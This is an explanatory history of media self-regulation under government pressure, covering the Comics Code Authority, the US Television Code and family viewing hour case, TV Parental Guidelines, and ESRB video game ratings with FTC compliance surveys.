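Between 1950 and 1953 the number of comic book titles more than doubled, to over 650. By early 1954 crime and horror made up about a fifth of the industry's output. The best-known critic was Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who treated young offenders and argued that crime comics corrupted children. Carol Tilley, a historian of comics reading, wrote in Boing Boing (2013) that Wertham wanted the government to restrict sales to the young, and that his definition of a crime comic was broad enough to include *Superman*.

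Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent* in spring 1954, and a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings in New York that April and June. Wertham testified, "I think Hitler was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry" (Library of Congress, 2022). Senator Estes Kefauver questioned Gaines about an EC cover that showed a severed head and a bloody axe. Gaines said it was in good taste for a horror comic, and *The New York Times* reported the exchange on its front page.

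Many wholesalers soon refused EC's comics. Gaines invited other publishers to a meeting, hoping to form an association that would fight legislation and work with psychologists to find out whether comics caused delinquency. The nine publishers who came first voted to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles, which would have ended Gaines's best-selling comics. He walked out, according to Mitchell's *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* (2013).

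In September the publishers announced the Comics Magazine Association of America, and 28 of the 31 publishers had joined by December. The association hired Charles Murphy, a New York City magistrate, to run its reviewing office, the Comics Code Authority. Murphy took the job on condition that members cancel their horror comics, and they cancelled 35 titles before the code existed.

### From artwork to newsstand

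The Code, announced on 26 October 1954, had 41 provisions. Good had to triumph over evil in every story, and criminals had to be punished. Publishers could not use "horror" or "terror" in a title, and "crime" could not appear alone on a cover. The Code banned vampires, werewolves, ghouls and the walking dead, as well as nudity, profanity, any hint of seduction and any portrayal of police or judges that might create disrespect for authority. It discouraged too much slang and recommended good grammar. A general clause prohibited anything else that went against the Code's "spirit and intent".

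A publisher sent its original artwork to Murphy's office before printing. Murphy and five reviewers read the pages, rejected some stories outright and listed the changes they wanted in others. Once they were satisfied, they stamped and microfilmed each page, and the publisher could print the seal on the cover. Several months later they compared the published comic with the microfilm, so a publisher could not restore a deleted panel without being caught. In the model of broken pledges, the chance of detection was close to 1.

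By late December the office had reviewed 400 issues, rejected 126 stories and gotten publishers to replace 5,656 panels, about 14 per issue. The most common changes were to drawings of women. Victor Gorelick, who later became an editor at Archie Comics, recalled that his first assignment as an art assistant was to remove cleavage and raise low-cut blouses.

The Authority could not stop anyone from publishing a comic, so enforcement depended on distribution. Printers shipped comics to about 950 independent wholesalers and 400 American News Company branches, which bundled them with other magazines for roughly 100,000 newsdealers. The dealers had little time to inspect the bundles. Some testified that wholesalers would withhold popular magazines from dealers who refused the horror comics, though distributors denied this.

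Senators had thought it impractical to ask 1,350 wholesale outlets to judge what was in comics. With the seal, wholesalers only had to look at the cover. Amy Kiste Nyberg, a historian of the Code, writes that they handled only approved comics, apart from Dell's and the literary adaptations in *Classics Illustrated*. John Goldwater, the association's president, had said that distributors would not block unapproved comics, since doing so might be illegal, but they refused to handle EC's.

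Wholesalers also had reason to care about the seal, because many towns were campaigning against comics and states were passing laws. By July 1955 about a dozen states had banned certain comics or restricted their sale. New York's law made it a crime to publish comics devoted mainly to subjects such as horror or brutality. Moore found that North Dakota's law directed police and judges to consider the Code and its seal when deciding whether a comic was obscene, which gave a private code some legal weight. The publishers had hoped to prevent such laws. They were more successful in Washington, where the subcommittee called the Code a step "in the right direction" and proposed no federal ban on crime or horror comics.

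### What the seal was worth

The reviewers overlooked some problem advertisements. In February 1955 Wertham appeared before New York legislators with a bullwhip and a throwing knife that he had ordered through an advertisement in an approved comic. Forty-seven comics had advertised the catalogue that sold both items. Murphy cancelled the advertisements and called them an oversight.

A citizens' committee in Cincinnati provided a broader check. It had rated comics every year since before the Code, and Mitchell gives its results. The share of comics it found unobjectionable fell from 41 per cent in 1954 to 37 per cent in 1955, then rose to 57 per cent in 1956. But in 1956 the committee objected at least in part to 105 of the 203 comics with the seal, and to only 10 of the 65 without it. This difference doesn't show that review made comics worse, because most of the unapproved comics that reached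 newsstands presumably came from Dell and *Classics Illustrated*, which had never published horror. As with Responsible Care, the companies with the worst records had the most reason to join.

### "Judgment Day"

In 1953 EC had published "Judgment Day", a science fiction story by Al Feldstein and the artist Joe Orlando. An astronaut from Earth visits a planet of robots to decide whether it may join a galactic empire. He turns the planet down because its robots segregate each other by colour. In the last panel he removes his helmet, and the reader sees that he is black.

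Two years later the Authority rejected a story that EC had planned for *Incredible Science Fiction*, and EC offered "Judgment Day" in its place. According to Popverse, Feldstein recalled Murphy saying, "It can't be a Black man." Changing the astronaut's race would have removed the point of the story. EC printed it with the astronaut unchanged in the issue dated January–February 1956.

Nyberg found three accounts of how this happened. Gaines said in an interview that Murphy objected to the sweat on the astronaut's face under the rule against ridiculing a race, and gave in when Gaines threatened to sue. In another, EC never got approval and printed the seal anyway. Gaines's business manager said Murphy objected to the robots because he believed on religious grounds that only humans could think. In a popular retelling on the fan blog Codedread, Murphy accepts the black astronaut and then demands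 that the sweat be removed.

Much of this account comes from people at EC, who had good reason to dislike Murphy, so the dialogue may not be accurate. But nothing in the Code prohibited a black hero or a thinking robot. Its only rule on race prohibited attacks on racial groups, and "Judgment Day" was an attack on segregation. Members had agreed to accept all of Murphy's decisions, and the clause about "spirit and intent" let him object to almost anything. In most versions of the story, EC got its way by threatening to sue or go to the press, not through any procedure in the Code.

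### Did larger publishers use the Code against EC?

Gaines left the association in October 1955, and that issue was EC's last comic. He concentrated on *Mad*, which the Code didn't cover because it was a magazine. In a comment on Econlib (2010), a writer on comics argued that larger publishers had used the Code as cover for collusion. The Code did little harm to companies such as National, the publisher of *Superman*, but it devastated EC, whose edgier comics had been competing with theirs. National also controlled its own distributor, which gave it influence over newsstands.

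Some evidence supports this. Goldwater was co-publisher of Archie Comics, and people from National and Atlas, the future DC and Marvel, sat on a special committee of the association, according to Monkeys Fighting Robots' *Context Is Key*. National also had less to change. Its distributor's circulation director told senators that National's editors already followed a detailed code of their own (*Testimony of Harold Chamberlain, Circulation Director*). The publishers' first vote would have removed the titles that Gaines depended on.

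But EC was in trouble before the Code existed. Wholesalers were already refusing its comics when Gaines called his meeting, and in September 1954 he cancelled his crime and horror titles himself, which he said cost $250,000 a year. He joined the association near the end of that year because distributors would not carry his comics without a seal, but even with one they sold badly. Weird Retro's *Judgment Day! EC Comics Against Comic Code Racism* also blames the failure of a new line of illustrated fiction and the bankruptcy of EC's distributor. Atlas published horror too, so at least one of the supposed conspirators lost some business because of the rules.

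The argument is weaker for the industry as a whole. Monthly sales fell from an estimated 90 million copies in 1953 to about 40 million at the end of 1955. If crime and horror were a fifth of sales, as they were of output, losing all of them would explain only 18 million of the 50 million lost. The Code also made other genres blander, and some parents may have stopped buying comics altogether. But children were also turning to television. *Comic book readers at the center of Fredric Wertham's lies* (Tilley, 2019) reports that in 1951 the stepmother of a girl at a clinic where Wertham's colleagues worked said the girl was reading fewer comics now that the family had a television. The market was also overcrowded after three years of rapid growth.

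The Code and the wholesalers therefore probably do more to explain which comics vanished than how far sales fell. The larger publishers wrote rules that suited them and hurt a rival, but it is much less clear that they intended to drive him out or that he would have survived without the rules.

Dell, which sold 435 million comics in 1953, did well outside the scheme. Its publisher, George Delacorte, complained that people thought its comics were bad because they lacked the seal, so from March 1955 Dell printed its own "Pledge to Parents". Wholesalers kept carrying comics from Dell, the largest publisher, whose titles few people objected to, but they did not make the same exception for EC.

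### Wertham's altered evidence

Wertham's *Seduction of the Innocent* had no citations, and almost no researcher could see his papers for nearly thirty years, until the Library of Congress opened them in 2010. Tilley then compared his case notes with the book and showed in *Seducing the Innocent* (2012) that he had altered children's words and ages and left out other explanations for their behaviour.

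The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* gives several examples of differences between Wertham's accounts and the notes. Wertham linked *Batman* to a 13-year-old who had sexually abused another boy, and called him a special devotee of the comic. In the notes, the boy preferred *Superman*, crime comics and war comics, and the other boy had previously assaulted him. Wertham attributed the words of Carlisle, a 15-year-old, to what appear to be five different boys, and left out Carlisle's remark that he had learned about robbery from films. He blamed comics for the truancy of Dorothy, a 13-year-old he had never met, without mentioning her reading disability or her gang.

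In her 2019 lecture, Tilley added the case of Richard. Wertham described him as an 11-year-old who had shot at a policeman with an air gun, but Richard was 12 and another boy had fired the gun.

Nyberg thinks it is unfair to dismiss Wertham as a failed social scientist, because his case against comics came from his psychiatric practice and a serious interest in how culture affects behaviour. That may excuse his lack of statistics, but it doesn't excuse changing what his patients said. Tilley's findings show that the most influential evidence against crime comics was unreliable, though not that the comics were harmless.

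People had good reason at the time to doubt that comics caused delinquency. In 1949 the sociologist Frederic Thrasher wrote that neither Wertham nor anyone else had produced acceptable evidence either way. The senators cited him and reported that most experts thought comics were unlikely to make a well-adjusted child delinquent, but argued that publishers should remove anything potentially harmful without waiting for proof. Murphy himself said that in nine years as a magistrate he had never known anyone in a case to blame a child's misdeeds on comics. But in a Gallup poll in November 1954, 70 per cent of respondents thought comics were partly to blame for teenage crime.

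Acting before the evidence is complete can be reasonable when children may be at risk. But an industry under such pressure has to satisfy its critics, and the fastest way is to prohibit whatever they complain about. This is probably why a campaign against juvenile crime produced rules on slang and divorce. The publishers could have promised to revise the Code as research came in, or paid for the research themselves. Gaines had proposed looking into the question, but the others banned words without doing so first.

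### How the Code ended

The Code long outlasted the alarm that produced it. Its first major revision came in 1971, after Marvel asked to publish a Spider-Man story about drug abuse. The association refused, but the request led it to review its rules. This account follows Nyberg's description of the association's files; Marvel's editor Stan Lee often told the story as one of defiance, leaving out that Marvel had first asked permission. The new version relaxed the limits on crime stories and allowed horror again. Vampires and werewolves could return if writers handled them in the manner of classic literature. Zombies stayed banned because they lacked that literary tradition, so Marvel used the name "zuvembies" for its own.

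Marvel published the three Spider-Man issues without the seal. The association punished Marvel with a reprimand at a special meeting, where the company's representative promised not to do it again. The association then added rules on how to depict drug use.

A new way of selling comics did much more damage to the Code. In the direct market, specialist distributors took orders from comic shops and supplied them without going through the magazine wholesalers. These shops were willing to sell comics without the seal, so new publishers could reach readers without joining the association, and some of them made comics for adults. The association's own members created separate lines for the shops and did not submit them for review. The Production Code had weakened in a similar way after the studios lost control of their cinemas.

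In the 1980s DC called the 1971 rules an embarrassment and considered dropping the seal. In 1989 the association replaced those rules with a statement of general principles and a set of detailed guidelines that it forbade anyone to release to the public, so parents could no longer read all the rules behind the seal.

The seal mattered less as general retailers stopped stocking comics. Marvel left in 2001 and began deciding for itself what to publish and rating its own comics by age, much as film companies had done since 1968. By 2010 some publishers, including Archie, were printing the seal on comics they had not sent for review, as members of the 1948 association had done. DC dropped the seal in January 2011, and Archie announced a day later that it would do the same.

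## American television: codes, courts and a ratings deadline set by law

A television station in the United States needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which renews it only if the station serves the public interest. Comics publishers needed no such licence. Control over licences let officials press broadcasters to adopt rules that the officials probably could not have imposed directly, and in 1976 a federal court ruled that they had gone too far. An antitrust case over advertising later ended the industry's code. When Congress wanted programme ratings in 1996, it wrote a threat of government action into a statute and set a deadline.

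### The Television Code

In the early 1950s Senator William Benton proposed a National Citizens Advisory Board for Radio and Television, which would have reported to Congress each year on how well broadcasters served the public. Hoping to prevent this, the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's trade body, issued a Television Code in December 1951 that took effect the next year. The Code prohibited profanity, illicit sex and horror for its own sake, among other things, and limited the minutes of advertising in each hour.

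About two-thirds of stations subscribed to the Code at the start. The share was still just over 65 per cent in 1978, but those stations accounted for an estimated 85 per cent of viewing, according to *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (Greene, 1982), the antitrust ruling that later helped to end the Code. Subscribers could display a "Seal of Good Practice". After a formal hearing, the NAB could suspend a station that broke the rules, and the station then lost the seal.

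Losing the seal was a weak penalty. The big studios' cinemas had refused films without a seal, and most comics without one never reached the newsstand, but a television station without one kept broadcasting. The Code had more force over advertisers. The NAB said that national advertisers had to make their commercials comply to get them onto the networks. The Code's staff also spent more of their effort on commercials than on programmes.

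### How the family viewing hour came about

In June 1974, after two decades of complaints in Congress about violence on television, the House Appropriations Committee ordered the FCC to report by the end of the year on what it was doing to protect children, and mentioned possible "punitive action" against the commission. Richard Wiley, the FCC's chairman, doubted that he could lawfully regulate violent programmes, because of the First Amendment and because the Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor broadcasts. His staff drafted formal proposals, but he wanted something "more quick and more dramatic".

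Network executives recorded Wiley's campaign in memos that a federal judge later quoted at length in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (Ferguson, 1976). In October Wiley told a broadcasters' meeting that if self-regulation failed, government action might be needed "whether you like it or whether I like it". In November he proposed to the networks' Washington executives that unsuitable programmes carry warnings and air later in the evening, perhaps after nine o'clock.

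On 22 November he met the network presidents. He suggested that the FCC might add questions about sex and violence to its licence renewal forms, or publish a policy statement on what it expected of stations. The three networks together owned fifteen stations. David Adams, the vice-chairman of NBC, called these remarks "not very veiled threats". Five days later Adams advised NBC's president that a common approach by all the networks would be better than "driving the matter to regulatory action".

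Arthur Taylor, the president of CBS, was willing to clean up the early evening only if his competitors had to do the same. CBS had once replaced its children's programmes with more socially useful ones and lost the audience to independent stations that picked up the old programmes. This was a typical free-rider problem, and Wiley's pressure offered a way to solve it.

The industry did not want to be seen giving in. On 18 December *The New York Times* reported that Wiley might use the prospect of public hearings as leverage, and Taylor angrily told Wiley to keep quiet. CBS had been drafting its proposal as a letter to Wiley, but a draft from the same day was addressed to the chairman of the NAB's code board, which made it a proposal for self-regulation rather than a reply to a regulator.

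NBC and ABC announced their own family viewing policies in early January 1975, but both opposed letting the NAB enforce one. They gave way at a code board meeting on 4 February, two weeks before the FCC was due to report to Congress. The NAB's television directors approved the code amendment in April. Under it, entertainment unsuitable for a general family audience should not run in the first hour of network prime time or the hour before, which meant seven to nine o'clock in the East. In the Midwest the protected period ended at eight, and a station manager from Duluth asked how the networks could justify that.

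The directors' key vote was 11 to 4. Richard Jencks of CBS, who had lobbied for the rule, told colleagues that a substantial majority would have voted against it in a secret ballot.

The rule soon led CBS to move *All in the Family*, a comedy about a bigoted father and his liberal relatives, to a later hour. In the negotiations, the show had become the usual example of what families should not see. A CBS executive thought the Code's director would approve it but the full board would overrule him.

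### Persuasion or coercion?

The writers', directors' and actors' unions sued, along with Tandem Productions, the maker of *All in the Family*. Wiley testified that he had only offered "some thoughts", and the networks credited Taylor with the policy. Ferguson accepted that Taylor was partly sincere and that the public was unhappy about violence. But he found that neither the networks nor the NAB would have adopted the policy without Wiley's threats, which he called an "indispensable cause".

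He read the First Amendment as allowing officials to suggest programming ideas but not to threaten broadcasters into adopting them. He relied on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission had sent a distributor lists of books it considered objectionable and reminded it that the commission could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the distributor stopped selling the books, and the Supreme Court treated the commission's actions as censorship. The networks were in a similar position. They might well have defeated the FCC in court, but only after expensive proceedings and with their licences at risk.

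Wiley had also bypassed the federal rulemaking procedure, which requires an agency to give notice and hear from the public. When a citizens' group asked to observe his meetings with the networks, he refused.

Ferguson also held the networks and the NAB liable, because they had agreed to let a national board make some of the programming choices that each station had a duty to make itself. This reasoning applied to any code on programme content that the NAB enforced, even without government threats. He let any broadcaster keep the family hour if it independently thought it was good policy, and he refused to make CBS move *All in the Family* back.

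The ruling lasted three years. In *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc* (Sneed, 1979), the appeals court set it aside because the FCC should have considered the complaints first. The court did not decide whether Wiley had violated the First Amendment, but it doubted Ferguson's premise that individual stations had such complete control over the choice of programmes. It also observed that people tend to praise such pressure as leadership when they like the results. The decision left the FCC to judge the conduct of its own former chairman, and in 1983 it found no improper coercion. The parties had settled by January 1985, so no appeals court ever ruled on the constitutional question.

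James Quello, an FCC commissioner at the time, defended informal pressure as a sensible first step. He argued that if an industry agrees it has a problem, a regulator can hold back formal measures until it sees whether self-regulation works. This is reasonable when the regulator could make the rule if self-regulation failed. But Wiley was threatening action that he believed raised serious constitutional problems, so for him informal pressure was a way around the limits on his power.

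Later chairmen still used the technique. In 2004, when the NAB was considering a new code, Michael Powell told broadcasters that they would not want the government to write a "Red Book" of rules on indecency (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Powell endorses broadcast industry imposed code conduct*, 2004).

The Supreme Court returned to the question in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo had run the New York department that regulates insurers. The National Rifle Association alleged that after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she offered to go easy on unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and urge companies to avoid it, but may not use regulatory power to coerce them into punishing or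 suppressing its speech. To assess coercion, the Court considered what Vullo said, her authority over the companies, how they understood her, and whether she mentioned consequences.

Most of this would count against Wiley, who had power over licences and raised renewals with executives who recorded it as a threat. But *Vullo* concerned a regulator's hostility to a group's political views, and courts have long allowed more regulation of broadcasting than of print. The broadcasters would have a stronger case today, but they would not be certain to win.

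In the economic model of self-regulation, a threat is the probability that a law will pass. For companies that deal in speech, it also matters who makes the threat and how. A legislator can introduce a bill and argue for it in public, and a court can strike down the law if it passes. The House committee that started the affair was never a defendant. A regulator who makes threats in private leaves much less for a court to review.

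### The antitrust case

While the family viewing case was on appeal, the Department of Justice attacked another part of the Code. In June 1979 it sued the NAB over three kinds of advertising rule, arguing that competitors had agreed to restrict the supply of commercial time and so raised its price:

| Rule | What it required of network stations | Result in March 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits | At most 9½ minutes of commercials an hour in prime time, plus half a minute of promotion, and 16 minutes of non-programme material at other times | Left for trial |
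| Interruptions | In general, at most four an hour in prime time, with up to five announcements in each | Left for trial |
| Multiple products | No more than one product in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds | Illegal |

Greene found the multiple-product rule the easiest to judge. A company that wanted to mention two products in 30 seconds had to buy a full minute, which could cost over $100,000 more on a popular programme. The rule hurt small firms most. A company with one successful product could not use a few seconds of its commercial to launch another, while a larger rival could afford the full minute. The rule increased demand for advertising time, and Greene held it illegal without a trial on its effects.

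The Code's other limits were harder to judge because television time would be scarce even without them. An hour has only 60 minutes, and the government issues a limited number of licences. A trial would have had to establish whether the Code further reduced the supply of commercials and whether that raised prices.

The NAB argued in its defence that the Code was voluntary. Greene replied that stations had agreed to follow it and that the NAB monitored them, and he quoted an official who said the power to expel a station had "its own inhibiting value". The NAB's effective enforcement therefore weakened this defence. Greene also refused to weigh the benefit to viewers of fewer commercials, because under Supreme Court precedent competitors may not decide for themselves that the public would be better off with less competition.

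Official approval did not exempt the Code from antitrust law either. The FCC had said that the Code's limits on advertising in children's programmes were comparable to rules it would otherwise have considered making. Judge Greene left for trial the question of how much weight that approval should carry, but held that only Congress could grant an exemption. Antitrust law also applies to joint commitments by AI companies. It does not make every joint standard illegal, but competitors take a greater legal risk by promising to limit what they sell than by promising to label it.

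Both sides settled before trial without admitting anything, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982). The NAB gave up its limits on the amount, number and length of commercials. It had already suspended the Code's programme standards after Ferguson's ruling. With little of the Code left to defend and further litigation possible, it dissolved the rest in January 1983.

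Many of the rules survived in codes written by the networks' own standards departments. A network that decides alone what to broadcast makes no agreement with its competitors, but it also has no assurance that they will do the same.

### A deadline in a statute

In 1990 Congress used the power Greene had described and gave broadcasters a three-year antitrust exemption so that they could agree on guidelines about violence. The networks published joint standards in 1992, and the following year they began putting warnings on violent programmes.

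Congress went further in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which required new television sets to contain a V-chip. The chip reads a rating in the broadcast signal and blocks programmes rated above a level the parent has set. By 2000 all new sets with screens of 13 inches or more had to have one. The chip was useless without ratings, so the Act gave the industry a year to create a system acceptable to the FCC and agree to transmit its ratings. If it did not, the FCC would appoint an advisory committee and issue guidelines based on its recommendations.

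This was a threat of a different kind from Wiley's:

| | Family viewing hour | Programme ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the threat | FCC chairman, in speeches and private meetings | Act of Congress |
| What the industry had to do | Move unsuitable programmes out of the early evening | Rate programmes and transmit the ratings |
| Consequence of refusing | Unspecified FCC action, perhaps involving licences | Guidelines written by the FCC with an advisory committee |
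| Role of the public | Excluded from the meetings | Could comment to the FCC on the proposed system |

The fallback was fairly mild, because the Act did not force anyone to rate a programme under the FCC's guidelines and required distributors to transmit a rating only if the programme had one. It also barred the FCC from basing its guidelines on political or religious content. The industry mainly stood to lose control over the design of the ratings system, but that was apparently enough to make it act. Within a month of the Act's passage, broadcasters, cable companies and film studios pledged to create a system together.

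They announced the TV Parental Guidelines in December 1996 and began using them on 1 January 1997. Jack Valenti, who had introduced the film ratings that served as the model, led the work. The ratings run from TV-Y, for all children, through TV-Y7, TV-G, TV-PG and TV-14 to TV-MA, for adults. (The last was originally TV-M, but there was a trademark dispute.)

Parents' groups objected that age categories did not show what a programme contained. A parent who minded violence but not swearing could not tell which had led to a TV-PG rating. In the summer of 1997 the industry agreed to add letters: V for violence, S for sexual situations, L for coarse language, D for suggestive dialogue, and FV for fantasy violence in programmes for older children. In return, several leading members of Congress agreed to hold off on further legislation for a few years. NBC, one of the largest networks, refused to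 use the letters.

The FCC accepted the revised system in March 1998, more than a year after the statutory deadline, and never used the fallback. The arrangement is closer to co-regulation than the usual label "voluntary" suggests, because a public authority had to approve it. Although the FCC approved the categories and procedures, it does not check individual ratings.

### Who rates the programmes

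Networks and programme makers rate their own programmes, episode by episode. The industry justified this by arguing that no panel of parents could watch about 2,000 hours of programming a day. News, sport and advertisements carry no rating.

This creates a conflict of interest that the film system partly avoids. Many advertisers stay away from TV-MA programmes, so a network may lose money by rating a programme honestly. The categories are also loose, since a TV-PG programme may contain "moderate" violence and a TV-14 programme "intense" violence. In *Self-Regulation and the Media*, Campbell (1999) lists five factors that may explain why self-regulation succeeds or fails. One is measurable standards, and the others are public participation, industry incentives, industry structure and the government's ability to regulate. Campbell concludes that media self-regulation rarely lives up to the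 claims made for it, though it has sometimes usefully supplemented regulation.

A Monitoring Board hears complaints about ratings. Its members all came from the industry until the 1997 agreement added five from advocacy groups, who are heavily outnumbered. The board can ask a network to reconsider a rating but cannot fine it. Viewers can at least complain that a rating is too lenient, which the film appeals process does not allow.

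### Accuracy and use

Early research found that networks left out many of the content letters. In 1998, Dale Kunkel and colleagues compared ratings with programme content for the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation. They found that roughly four in five programmes containing violence lacked a V, the letter for violence. Some of that violence was mild, and the system never required a V for every violent act. The age categories were more reliable, since programmes with higher ratings generally had stronger content.

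Joy Gabrielli and colleagues found similarly mixed results in a 2016 study of 17 series, published in *Pediatrics*. The ratings helped to identify sexual content and gory violence, but were poor at distinguishing programmes by their overall amount of violence. Violence was common even in series rated for seven-year-olds. The sample is too small to show how often ratings are wrong across television.

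The law put the V-chip in millions of homes, but few parents used it. In a 2004 Kaiser survey, 15 per cent of parents said they had used it, while about half said they had used the ratings at some point. Many parents whose sets had a V-chip did not know it was there.

In 2019 Congress asked the FCC whether the ratings matched the programmes' content and whether the Monitoring Board was dealing with the public's concerns. The Parents Television Council, a campaign group, argued that networks underrated programmes to keep their advertisers and that a board drawn mostly from the industry would not stop them. Broadcasters pointed to surveys in which most parents said they were satisfied with the ratings, and to the small number of complaints.

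A small number of complaints is weak evidence when few people know where to complain. The FCC's staff had 90 days to report and did not measure the accuracy of ratings themselves. They concluded that the board had not been accessible or transparent enough, and suggested that it hold a public meeting each year and report on the complaints it received. Twenty-two years after the system began, they also suggested that the board consider random checks of ratings, a basic way to measure accuracy.

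Streaming services such as Netflix and Hulu have adopted the ratings without a legal duty to do so. The ratings may also have discouraged some harmless material. In 2021 writers and directors of animated series told the news site *Insider* that concern about ratings was one of the pressures to cut LGBTQ characters and storylines.

In April 2026 the FCC opened a review and asked, among other things, whether programmes rated suitable for children should include what it called "controversial gender identity issues". The FCC is at least asking in public, as Ferguson said it should have done in 1974. But broadcasters still depend on the FCC for their licences, and may change their ratings before it adopts any rule.

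## Video game ratings and the shops that enforced them

American video game companies set up a rating board in 1994 because senators were threatening to create a federal one. The board decides which games are suitable only for people of 17 and over, but it relied on shops to turn younger customers away. Between 2000 and 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, repeatedly sent teenagers into shops to try to buy these games. Nearly all the shops sold to them at first, but few did by the end.

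### A federal commission in waiting

On 9 December 1993, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Herb Kohl and Byron Dorgan held a hearing on violent video games, at a time of unusually high violent crime. The senators showed footage from two games, according to Sega Saturn Shiro's *Former U.S. Sen. Byron Dorgan on the Night Trap Hearing* (2026). In *Mortal Kombat*, one fighter could tear out another's spine. *Night Trap* used filmed actors and included bloody attacks on scantily clad women. Mental Floss reports that Lieberman would have preferred to ban such games but pressed for ratings because he saw a First Amendment problem with a ban.

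In February 1994 the three U.S. senators introduced the *Video Game Rating Act of 1994*. It would have created a commission of five presidential appointees, who would spend a year helping the industry develop voluntary ratings and then judge whether these were adequate. The commission would close if they were, and otherwise could require companies to tell buyers about violence and sex in their games. It could not ban a game or restrict who could buy one, so the industry mainly stood to lose control over the labels, as broadcasters did two years later. Lieberman and Kohl had promised to withdraw the bill if the industry policed itself, and Congress never passed it.

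The game companies first had to agree on a rating system. The film industry's association offered to rate games for them, according to *Part 3* of an oral history commissioned by the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) (Harris, 2019). The game companies declined, partly because film studios competed with them for people's leisure time. Sega already rated its own games, but Nintendo would not adopt anything its main rival had created. The industry therefore hired Arthur Pober, the child education expert who had helped Sega design its ratings, to create new ones. The ESRB opened in September 1994.

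### The rival scheme for computer games

Games for personal computers came mostly from other companies, whose own trade association backed a separate scheme run by a new Recreational Software Advisory Council. The Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Makers Unveil Consumer Rating System* (1994) compared the two schemes. The ESRB would have three people look at a game's most extreme content and choose an age group. Under the rival scheme, the maker answered a questionnaire and attested that the answers were honest. The label then showed the level of violence, sex and bad language on a scale of 1 to 4, but gave no age group.

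The computer game makers thought review panels would be slow, expensive and subjective, and that parents could decide for themselves once they knew what was in a game. Parents' groups made a similar case for content labels on television in 1997. But when the senators heard about both game rating schemes in July 1994, they were more critical of the computer game makers' scheme than of the ESRB's, Supermarket News reported.

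Sony did a lot to settle the contest by requiring an ESRB rating for every game on its first PlayStation, which it was about to launch. Publishers had little choice, because console makers license the games that run on their machines. *Part 4* (Harris, 2020) quotes a Sony executive who said the company wanted "edgier" games for adults but also wanted to give families peace of mind. The PlayStation sold very well, the ESRB's ratings spread with it, and the rival council closed in 1999.

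Toys R Us and Walmart, the two largest game retailers, also promised to sell only rated games. The senators' bill would have exempted the industry from antitrust law while it developed ratings, but not if an agreement led to a boycott. Like the television networks after 1983, each shop or console maker could reduce the legal risk by setting its policy independently. Walmart was less willing to check customers' ages, which an official called "cumbersome". When the ESRB began, it therefore had businesses that would require games to be rated, but it lacked shops that would use the ratings to restrict sales.

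### How a game gets its rating

The main ratings are E for everyone, E10+ for ages 10 and over, T for 13 and over, M for 17 and over, and AO for adults only. The label also describes the content, for example "blood and gore", and certain features, such as loot boxes. The ESRB's *Ratings Process* and Harris (2020), in *Part 6*, of the oral history, describe the procedure for games sold in boxes:

1. The publisher answers a long questionnaire about violence, sex, language, gambling and other content, and pays a fee.
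2. It submits a video of typical play and the most extreme scenes, with enough context to explain them. It must also disclose relevant content that is on the disc but locked.
3. At least three raters watch the video. Each writes down a rating before they discuss it, so that nobody simply goes along with the others.
4. Staff compare the recommendation with the ratings of similar games. They can overrule the raters, but rarely do.
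5. The publisher accepts the rating or changes the game and submits it again. It could also appeal to a panel of publishers, retailers and other professionals, according to a 2011 description by the ESRB.

The ESRB's raters do not play the games they rate. Staff play some games after release, usually for four or five hours, which can be a small part of a long game. The ESRB therefore depends on publishers to disclose everything, and if they don't, it can fine them up to $1 million and require them to correct the label.

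The board belongs to the industry's trade association and depends on publishers' fees, so it has much the same conflict of interest as the film raters. It keeps its raters' names secret, even from the publishers.

Console makers will not license an unrated game, and most shops will not stock one. Both generally refuse games rated AO (Adults Only) too, so a publisher whose game gets that rating has a strong reason to change it. The makers of *The Punisher* (2005), for example, turned its most violent scenes black and white to get an M (Mature) rating.

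### Marketing adult games to children

In June 1999, after the Columbine school shooting, President Clinton asked for a study of whether entertainment companies were marketing violent products to children. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2000) drew on marketing plans obtained from 11 game publishers. Since 1995, the industry's code had prohibited advertising aimed at people too young for a game's rating. But the publishers had targeted children under 17 for 83 of the 118 violent M-rated games in the study, or 70 per cent. For 60 of those 83 games, a plan explicitly included children under 17 in the target audience.

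Some of the plans show that marketers knew about the conflict. In one, they gave the target as males aged 17 to 34 because of the M rating, but added that "the true target is males 12-34". Sixteen companies placed more than 200 advertisements for M-rated games in two magazines whose readers were mostly 17 or younger. The packaging of an action figure based on an M-rated game recommended it for "Ages 4 and up".

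Film studios had marketed 35 of 44 violent R-rated films (80 per cent) to under-17s, and their association had no rule against it. The samples are not strictly comparable, but the game industry's rule evidently made little difference. The game industry's trade association could seek fines, but the FTC found no case in which a violation had led to a fine. Parents could see the advertisements but not the marketing plans that specified the intended audience.

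The ESRB introduced penalty points and fines in 2000 and issued new guidelines on targeting in 2001. That December the FTC (2001) praised the game industry's progress. The following June the FTC (2002) found that game companies were complying with the industry's limits on where they could advertise. Compliance had not ended the exposure that worried the FTC, because advertisements still appeared in some media with large teenage audiences.

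### Teenagers at the till

For the same investigation, the FTC sent unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 into 380 shops to try to buy an M-rated game. They succeeded 85 per cent of the time. Four retailers had promised to restrict such sales, but their shops still sold the game in 64 of 79 attempts, or 81 per cent. The difference from the overall figure could be due to chance.

The FTC repeated the test seven times over the next twelve years:

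| Survey | Share of teenagers who bought an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| May to July 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| October 2005 to January 2006 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| November 2010 to January 2011 | 13% |
| April to June 2012 | 13% |

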